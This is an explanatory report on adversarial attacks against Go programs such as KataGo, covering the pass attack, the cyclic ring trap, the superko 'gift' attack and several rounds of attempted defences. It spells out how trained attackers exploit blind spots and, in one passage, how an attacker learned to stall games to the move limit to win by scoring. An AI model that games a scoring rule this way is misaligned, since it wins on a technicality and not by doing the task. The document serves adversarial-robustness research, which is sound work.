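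Wang and colleagues first argued that their advance was to beat a stronger victim, since Timbers and colleagues had shown only that their replica played at least as well as a strong amateur. The replica is proprietary and had never played a human, so in the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of results against other programs. Depending on the chain, it ranked anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans. Timbers and colleagues may therefore have been the first to beat a program of professional strength. KataGo was a better test case because anyone could download it and check the result.

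### The pass attack in one game

In one published game, KataGo played White. The attacker walled off the upper-right corner and let KataGo take nearly everything else, then scattered stones across KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo evaluated the game as won and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game.

The attacker got points for its corner because there were no white stones in it, while KataGo got none for its empty points because black stones remained among them. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, noted that a single white stone in the corner, even a hopeless one, would have given KataGo the win.

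A made-up position shows how large the swing can be. Each side has placed 45 stones, and ten of Black's are scattered through White's area.

| Part of the board | Human scoring | Tromp-Taylor scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Black's corner: 35 stones, 30 empty points | Black 65 | Black 65 |
| Black's 10 scattered stones | White 10 | Black 10 |
| White's 45 stones | White 45 | White 45 |
| The other 241 empty points | White 241 | Nobody |
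| Komi | White 6.5 | White 6.5 |
| Result | White wins by 237.5 | Black wins by 23.5 |

KataGo's real misjudgments were about this size. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions are very different from anything in KataGo's self-play games. A neural network can learn to judge them, since the attacker's much smaller network predicted a 98.6% win rate in these games and the attacker won 98.8%.

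The weakness was broad enough for simple scripts to exploit, though less reliably than the trained attacker did. A script that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. The older network at the start of the curriculum lost every game to this script and to another that played at random anywhere. The scripts won mostly through komi, so they almost never won as Black. The trained attacker won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. A researcher who tried to copy the attacker's style by hand failed under the experiment's settings.

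### How far the attack reached

The best attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when Latest played without search. Training the attacker took about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. Training KataGo would have taken at least 15,881 days on the same processor, so the attacker used at most about 0.13% as much computation.

It was also narrowly specialised. As it improved against Latest, its win rate against the older network at the start of the curriculum fell from above 90% to about 22%. It also played terrible Go. Tony Wang, a novice and the paper's joint first author, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points, according to *Human games* from FAR AI, the research group behind much of the project.

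A small amount of search by KataGo was enough to stop the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the sampling attacker won only 15.3% of games, and giving the attacker more visits did not help. The recursive attacker won 87.8% at 8 visits but 8% at 16. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* puts the attack's limit at around 8 visits, where it estimates that KataGo is about as good as a player in the world's top 500, which is far from superhuman.

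The 2022 version reported that the attack worked even when KataGo used much more search. The recursive attacker won more than 99% of games against KataGo at 32 visits, and a sampling attacker using 4,096 visits won 54% against KataGo at 64 visits, a level the paper called near-superhuman. The researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches and got the lower figures. The revised figures are the ones to use, and they support a narrower claim, that the attack beats KataGo's network when it plays without search or with very little.

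### Did KataGo really lose?

Most Go players who looked at the games thought White had won easily. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a discussion on the forum of the Online Go Server, one player wrote that the researchers had not beaten KataGo and that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". Every ruleset on that server lets players remove dead stones, so the trick should not work there if the players agree on which stones are dead. A former moderator in the discussion recalled shutting down several bots after a cheat found a way to make them pass too early, and another player claimed to have used the trick against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, more than a year earlier.

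A more technical objection was that the researchers had tested KataGo under different rules from those it trained on. KataGo's self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules, except that a player did not have to capture dead stones inside "pass-alive" territory. If that exception covered the attacker's scattered stones, passing was correct under the training rules, and KataGo lost only because the test rules were stricter.

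Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, made this argument in a Reddit discussion. Gleave replied that, by definition, a group is pass-alive only if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo's walls in the disputed games did not meet that standard, so the relaxation did not apply and KataGo would have lost under its training rules as well. The researchers had also left the scoring code in their copy of KataGo unchanged. Pelrine accepted that the attack was more than a rules exploit, and later joined the project as an author.

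The experiment also did not depend on KataGo's "friendly passing" option, which Wang and colleagues had switched off. According to KataGo's release notes, this option makes it quicker to pass after an opponent does, without first clearing away dead stones. When they tried a bot with the option on, the researcher who had failed to copy the attack by hand succeeded, although the bot held the high amateur rank of 8 dan.

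The same argument took place in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One experienced player first dismissed the result as a product of automatic scoring. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo avoids the losing pass when it searches more. If KataGo were playing correctly under a different ruleset, more search should not change its move. The player withdrew the objection and agreed that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

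Wang conceded there that the attacker won on a technicality, but called it "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". A critic disputed the word "trained". KataGo's search applies the rule correctly because programmers coded it in, but self-play may have produced too few such positions for the network to learn the danger. Similar-looking positions with pass-alive walls would have been wins in training. The critic compared the network to a tired driver on a road strewn with lifelike dolls and a few real children. Drivers could be trained for that road, but that might make them slower or less alert to ordinary hazards. Similarly, extra caution about passing might weaken KataGo elsewhere or annoy its human opponents.

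The researchers have the better argument about the rules, because these positions were losses under the rules KataGo trained on, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. But the critics have a good argument that the attack matters little in practice. People rarely run KataGo with so little search, and human players would score the games as wins for KataGo. The pass attack exposed a real error in the network that KataGo's normal way of playing already corrects. The later section on learned red forces discusses how a tester should treat a win that depends on the scoring rules.

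### What KataGo's developer said

In xutw21's Reddit discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, called the research good and interesting overall but objected to describing KataGo at 64 visits as near-superhuman. That estimate comes from familiar positions, and a program that barely reaches a given level in those will need more search to reach it in strange ones. In serious competition, KataGo uses millions of visits per move.

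He also thought Go programs fail in unfamiliar positions more often than academics realise. Several strong programs misjudged the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening pattern, so badly that a well-prepared human could beat them with it. KataGo handles it only because he added hand-picked variations to its training. This supports the broader claim of Wang and colleagues that a program can be very strong on average and still have specific blind spots, though he played down their particular example.

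Wu also tried to reproduce the attack. He reported on Discord that the policy alone favored passing in the published positions, but that he could not get KataGo to pass there once it used even a tiny amount of search. Participants suggested that a different KataGo version, the researchers' modifications or a bug in KataGo's match-playing code might explain the discrepancy. The much lower win rates in the revised paper agree fairly well with his findings.

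Gleave, posting as ARGleave, sympathized with his view. He worried that AI developers were putting far more effort into scaling up neural networks than into methods that use search, and that they might expect robustness to come automatically with human-level average performance. A network that plays like a professional but throws away won games is a fair counterexample to that expectation, regardless of how the complete program plays.

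Some game theorists had the opposite complaint, that the result was not new. One critic on Twitter said textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a policy exploitable. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand. According to FAR AI, the patch prevents KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, which it could already identify with an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. After each search, the patch sets the probability of passing to zero if such a move remains.

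The attacker lost every game against the patched program (1,000 games according to the paper's main text, 1,600 according to an appendix). Since the patch changed little besides passing, these losses confirm that the attacker's earlier wins depended on the premature pass.

One drawback of the patch is that KataGo now plays on long after a game is decided. In the 2022 tests, the average game against the attacker grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. Another drawback is that the patch relies on an exact algorithm for a concept Go players had already worked out, and developers in other fields may have nothing comparable.

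The patch even created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so both should leave the area alone. In one example, KataGo without the patch passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version is not allowed to pass, so it has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5 points. One attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs and beat the patched program consistently, though it lost to the original. Another attacker, trained against the patched program, found the cyclic attack, which works against both versions even when they search deeply.

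## The cyclic attack on KataGo

In the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Unlike the pass attack, this doesn't depend on how the game is scored.

### How the attack unfolds

Go players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A surrounded group without two eyes has to break out or capture some of the stones around it before its liberties run out.

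The Go expert working with Wang and colleagues analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. The attacker opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that Go players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
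3. KataGo surrounds the small group. The surrounding stones join into one group that loops back on itself.
4. From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo is so strong in this area that it often plays elsewhere instead of responding.
5. At move 189, the attacker closes the trap. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo can no longer recover.

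Wang and colleagues believe that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. The trap was visible for most of the game, whereas strong players sometimes lose to traps too deep for them to work out.

The attacker depends almost entirely on one capture. In FAR AI's published games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, most of the attacker's wins were by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It also needs room to form the ring. On smaller boards, it won only at sizes of 12 by 12 and above, the same sizes at which it managed to form a ring.

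### How the attacker learned it

As in the pass attack, the attacker trained first against an early, weak KataGo network and worked up to Latest. This time every version it faced had the patch, and training continued as Latest used more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

After about 220 million training steps, before it adopted the ring, the attacker was beating Latest without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured at once. This rarely worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The attacker was mostly using rings by 270 million steps, but it still did poorly against search until nearly 500 million, when it learned to set traps that became inescapable more moves before the capture.

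As the adversary improved against the strong networks, its results against the earliest one got worse. The expert's explanation is that the weak network makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do when they cannot tell whether a group is in danger, and some of those moves happen to save the group. Latest wastes fewer moves on defence, which makes it a better player but also exposes it when it misjudges the danger.

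Training the attacker took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 100 times as much computation as the pass attack and 14.0% of the minimum estimate for training KataGo. KataGo's search late in the attacker's training used most of this computation, since the attacker played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

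### How often it wins

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these tests.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

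The original program loses as often as the patched one, so the attack does not exploit a side effect of the patch. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal games. The last two rows are also an answer to David Wu's objection to the pass attack, which was that KataGo uses millions of visits per move in serious competition.

Those two rows are less precise than the others because each covers only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between the two win rates could be chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also split the search across 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken KataGo for a given number of visits. Even so, KataGo examined more than 16,000 positions for each one the attacker did and still lost most of the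 games.

The attacker is still a poor player. Tony Wang beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass attacker by much more, so the cyclic attacker evidently plays somewhat better Go. In these games, its search assumed that its human opponents would play like KataGo without search, which probably hurt its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attack transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo.

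### How much search protects

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation and never make a mistake. With feasible amounts of search, the attacker wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this does not prove that KataGo judges the ring better. The attacker may win less because its model of KataGo assumes no search and so becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also happen to form fewer rings when it searches more deeply. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

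To distinguish between these explanations, the expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with larger budgets. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore improves its judgement of rings, at least against the older attacker used in this test, which had trained against opponents using no more than 256 visits.

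Against deeper search, the fully trained attacker sets longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games at the lower search level. A search is unlikely to correct the network's estimate until it reads nearly as far as the capture, and each extra move multiplies the continuations to check. KataGo missed traps only three moves long at 1,600 visits, but it solved five out of six with 500,000 visits and the last with 2.5 million.

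Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each one for a billion visits, about 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move every time. Even ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so adding search is not a realistic fix.

The measured win rates may understate KataGo's weakness, because a stronger attacker using the same strategy would presumably have won more often. The attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in five of those it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. When its search used a more accurate model of KataGo, the attacker found the winning move in all five positions.

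### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after the ring has become impossible to save. The attacker's estimates for the same games are less confident and change more gradually. The attacker has learned to evaluate these positions more accurately than KataGo, although it is a much weaker player.

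Wu's explanation is that the network learned a method of counting liberties that works for most groups but fails on rings. He gave it in the LessWrong discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Information crosses the board by passing from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of layers, which he compares to a game of telephone. A natural way to count liberties is to add each stone's liberties to the total passed from its neighbour, then pass the new total on.

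In a simplified version of this rule, stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties of its own, and its running count after layer $t$ is $m_i^{(t)}$. All the counts start at zero, and in the next layer

$$m_i^{(t+1)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t)}.$$

Along an open chain of stones, the last stone ends up with the correct total. A ring has no last stone, so the count continues around it and adds the same liberties again each time. If the ring has $n$ stones and $L$ liberties, the count reaches $kL$ after $kn$ layers. For example, a ring of 12 stones with three liberties left would have a count of nine after 36 layers, so a group about to be captured would look safe.

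A correct method would have to remember which points it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to mark the ones they have visited. Such code works on branching shapes but fails on loops. KataGo handles small rings correctly because a few layers can cover the whole shape and because such rings are extremely common in training games.

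Training put little pressure on the network to correct the error. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, one appears only every few years. A method that is right in more than 99.9% of games would be good enough for self-play, and learning the correct one would use more of the network's capacity.

The best evidence comes from Wu's edits to boards that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged the position accurately. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the group inside. The LessWrong post had questioned whether rings were the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo succeeds without a large ring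 and fails with one.

Wang and colleagues used similar pairs of positions to examine the network's internal activity. They changed one or two stones so that a ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (grids of numbers with one value for each point on the board) differed strongly between the two positions across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable differences. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was broken in both positions. The same channels changed after KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions.

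The network therefore responds to the ring itself, but these results do not show that it is counting liberties twice. The channels in layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error, because the retrained networks begin to diverge clearly from Latest at around layer 21. A stronger test would be to change those channels directly and check whether KataGo then saves its ring.

KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input from a hand-written routine, so a miscount is not the whole explanation. Its developer, David Wu, added this input because Go programs sometimes failed to see that a very large group was about to be captured. The error may lie in a broader judgement of safety, such as whether the group has real eyes or could gain more liberties. Wu was just over 70% confident, and only in the general idea that convolution and the rarity of rings are together the main cause.

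The role of convolution now looks less certain. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) suggested that a convolutional network might be unable to recognise rings in general, so retraining would only shift the weakness to other positions. FAR AI later trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a kind of network that does not rely on convolution, and it was vulnerable too. Convolution may still make the error easier to learn, but the error can occur without it. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in self-play, applies to both designs and is better supported.

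### Other programs make the same mistake

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, with no further training, against two other programs that are stronger than any human in ordinary play. Using the same ring trap, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's AI researchers. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker loses to novices.

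These win rates understate how much the programs share the error. Wu set up test positions for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. According to FAR AI, cyclic attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion who had argued that only KataGo had the fault withdrew the claim after seeing some of this evidence.

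Human players transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project and the strongest bot then available on the public server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

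Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won every time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and FAR AI reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) describes how others have repeated the attack, including Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher who demonstrated it on YouTube.

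The trained attacker had several disadvantages that Pelrine did not. Its search used KataGo's network to predict each opponent's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not predicted. The attacker's network had also learned only from games against KataGo. Wu suggests that other programs' habits may make them harder to steer into the particular shapes the attacker relies on. He thinks an attacker trained directly against those programs would probably win consistently, but Wang is less sure that a better model of the opponent would help.

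Pelrine had also learned a general idea that he could adapt to any opponent. According to the LessWrong post, the player builds a small group in the opponent's territory, lets the opponent surround it, loosely surrounds the surrounding stones, and then fills their liberties while the opponent plays elsewhere. This requires good ordinary Go, because the player has to keep the opponent from breaking out, win the race to capture, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine is roughly a 6-dan amateur, which the post compares to an international master in chess, while the trained attacker sometimes traps a ring of stones and then lets it go.

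These comparisons are not controlled. Leela Zero searched about a tenth as much in its nine games against Pelrine as it did against the trained attacker, and his wins at 100,000 visits are individual games. But the large difference suggests that a trained attacker's poor results against a new system are weak evidence that the system lacks the same flaw. Pelrine also needed no access to a victim's network, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, someone could discover an attack on an open-source program and then use it against a closed one.

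### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong amateurs can beat the best ones. An earlier version also called Go "unsolved", which drew complaints because a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, and nobody had ever done that for Go. The author dropped that wording but kept the claim about superhuman programs.

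One critic objected that the players who beat KataGo used a strategy discovered by a computer, with up to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The author replied that this is ordinary preparation. Nobody would say that a computer had beaten Magnus Carlsen if a chess player used one to study his games, found a refutation of an opening Carlsen liked, and beat him with it.

The critic thought the analogy breaks down if the computer can play millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen. The author answered that even then it would probably find only weaknesses that another elite player could exploit. That reply undermines the comparison with normal preparation, because KataGo has an unusual flaw that lets a novice-level player beat it almost every time, and no one expects Carlsen to have a flaw like that.

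The disagreement is largely about what "superhuman" means. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave said his team had started to call them "typically superhuman". These descriptions fit the evidence better than the post's title does. KataGo's exploitability is close to the maximum, but it still gets better results than any human against players who don't know the trick.

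A match in July 2026 shows how large that ordinary advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. The Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), reports that he won the third by 11.5 points after avoiding fights.

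Neither newspaper describes a ring trap. Shin protected his early lead and played sound Go, but he still needed a two-stone advantage to win narrowly. Pelrine, a much weaker player, beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. KataGo's developers had known about the flaw since 2022 and had been training newer networks to resist it. However, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that a new version of the attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

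## Attempts to make Go programs resistant

David Wu began training KataGo against the ring trap in December 2022. Newer versions soon beat the original attacker, but researchers at FAR AI kept training new attackers that beat those versions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked Wu's defended networks and tried two defences of their own. New attackers broke all three defences, though some of the attacks stopped working when the program searched more deeply.

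Go programs should be among the easier AI systems to defend. The best ones are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The cyclic attack is also so consistent that an experienced player can easily teach a novice how to stop it.

### Three meanings of robustness

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. They imagine an observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong and lets a human of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what comes next, choose those moves instead. If the human would consistently and intentionally do much better, the program is not human-robust. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can accidentally defuse a trap, but they lose this protection as they improve.

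Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation someone needs to train a winning attacker. For a victim $\pi_\nu$ and a target win rate $w$, it is

$$R_w(\pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \{\, C(\pi_\alpha) : u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \ge w \,\}$$

where $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the computation used to train the attacker and $u$ is its win rate. The attacker may use no more computation per move than the victim. An experiment can only give an upper bound, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has found. For a 50% win rate, the bound is never higher than the cost of training the victim, since a second program trained the same way would win half the games. It is therefore convenient to express an attack's cost as a fraction of the victim's.

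The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers played each defended program against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. Every program needed more search to beat its strongest attacker than to beat this copy, even though the attackers play poorly.

None of the defended programs is human-robust either, because an amateur could stop any of the attacks almost every time. Most of the ring attacks fail if the defender captures the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

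### Starting practice games from ring positions

To defend KataGo, Wu started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring trap was already under way. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

The defence worked well against the original attacker. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page of games published by FAR AI, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search. The researchers then continued training the attacker against the new network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured a ring, but now built it near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

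The same thing happened with a network from December 2023, which had a full year of this training. The original attacker could no longer beat it. A new attacker, fine-tuned over several months against a series of KataGo versions, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The new attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training had reduced the number of ring positions KataGo misjudged, so the attacker had to be more precise.

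In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then fine-tuned the May 2023 attacker against the newest network. The fine-tuned attacker learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

This last attack also took the least compute to develop. It needed 293 V100 GPU-days of further training, compared with 1,098 for the attack on the December network. Both had started from the same attacker. It won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained to beat that network. The researchers think the earlier attacker happened to settle on a narrow trick that was hard to improve. If so, the compute needed for a single attack reflects the attacker's luck in training as much as the strength of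 the defence.

Pelrine also found the larger ring easier to use. *Positional adversarial training*, another FAR AI page, reports that he beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He had failed more than 20 times before he managed to copy the earlier attack, although KataGo was using only 512 visits. He finally succeeded by disguising his last threat against the ring as an attempt to capture other stones, which was a natural move in its own right.

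### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original one saved before it learned to use rings. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it was trained with only 6% as much computation.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a player from recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, so the move is illegal. The attacker then uses the space to give a dead group the second eye it needs to live.

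In one of the published games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206, KataGo offered the attacker two stones, which did no harm. It did so again at move 344, this time next to a large dead group of the attacker's. The attacker captured the stones, KataGo could not recapture, and two moves later the group was safe. Another gift of stones at move 366 decided the game.

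KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. KataGo may make this mistake because superko hardly ever changes the best move and similar shapes are harmless in most games, so self-play does little to teach the network the exception. The weakness was probably not new. After the researchers told Wu about it, he found that older networks misjudged the same positions.

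More search largely stops the gift attack, because the gift's bad consequences follow within a few moves. The attacker's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512, where he could set up the right shapes but KataGo did not offer the stones. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift as a good move but not enough to find what follows, which a human can't easily arrange. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

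While training this attacker, the researchers also had to stop it from exploiting the limit of 900 moves per game. It learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it could win by stalling in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting all games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They disappeared only when the penalty was larger than that for the heaviest ordinary defeat.

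### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added new positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process, starting with the undefended KataGo network from 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo trained against the frozen attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the frozen KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker, a far larger share of adversarial games than Wu had used, and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

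KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker when it used 256 visits, and it continued to beat the attackers from earlier rounds. It rarely won 100% of games, even though the attackers were very weak players. After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained one more attacker, which won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. This attacker had never trained against KataGo using more than 512 visits.

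All nine attackers from these rounds captured rings. One built a very large group inside the ring, while others built small groups or set up local fights over repeated captures. A human who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

A real attacker may not follow the same path as the one used in training, so the researchers trained two more attackers against the final network without using the intermediate versions. One started from the early attacker that did not yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo ignores them and connects two parts of its ring, which fills one of the ring's last liberties. This attacker was trained with 5% of the computation used to produce the defended network and won 81% of games at 512 visits.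 The other, which began its games by passing several times, won 91%.

When KataGo searched more, both attacks mostly failed, winning only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Training the attackers further did not help, whereas the original attacker had quickly progressed from beating the undefended KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searches deeply.

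The attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games with KataGo searching 16 times as much, so the 4% does not show that the network is safe at high search. The original attacker had also stalled before it suddenly improved, so these two attackers might have done the same with more training.

The defence made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of games to the one it started from, a difference of about 107 Elo points. The final network was still clearly superhuman, but this drop in strength would matter more in a system without such a margin over human players.

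### Why attacks cost more to find than to block

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to train KataGo to resist them. Most of this difference comes from the number of training steps. The attackers needed 3,587 million steps, about 14 times KataGo's 256 million, and each of their steps took about 30% more GPU time.

KataGo faced an opponent that used the same trick in nearly every game, and it already played well enough to win once it judged those positions correctly. In the first round, KataGo's results stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. An attacker, by contrast, has to find a mistake that KataGo still makes and learn to cause it reliably, just after KataGo has learned to beat the attacker's previous method.

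As in the earlier attacks, the attacker has to train against opponents that search gradually deeper, and each increase makes the practice games take more computation. In the fourth round, the attacker moved from an easier version of KataGo directly to the full one at 64 visits and won only 3% of games. The researchers think they could have saved 420 GPU-days by starting against the full version at four visits.

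Limited computing power made the defence less thorough. From the fifth round to the eighth, the attackers trained against KataGo at no more than 64 visits, and in two of those rounds at no more than 16. KataGo then trained against these weaker attackers. This training was not enough, but a developer with the computing power to produce stronger and more varied attackers might do better.

A developer who uses this method has to produce both the attacks and the repairs, while an outsider needs only one attack that the developer missed, so the 18-to-1 ratio does not give defenders an advantage.

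Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or helping programs generalize better from each one. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods such as DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and has mastered the board game Stratego. Another option is to let the victim keep learning after release, but then people would be using a system that differs from the one its developers tested.

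### Replacing the convolutional network

For the third defence, the researchers tested Wu's suggestion that convolution partly causes the error. They replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two squares and can combine information from all of them in every layer. They trained it only on games played by transformer networks, so it could not learn the error by imitating a convolutional program.

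The new program was strong enough for a fair test. *Vision transformer*, FAR AI's page on the experiment, reports that the program won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after mishandling the flying dagger, an opening pattern that had also troubled earlier programs. The program won a rematch in which the same opponent agreed to avoid the pattern.

The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against this transformer-based program at 512 visits, despite never having trained against a transformer. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

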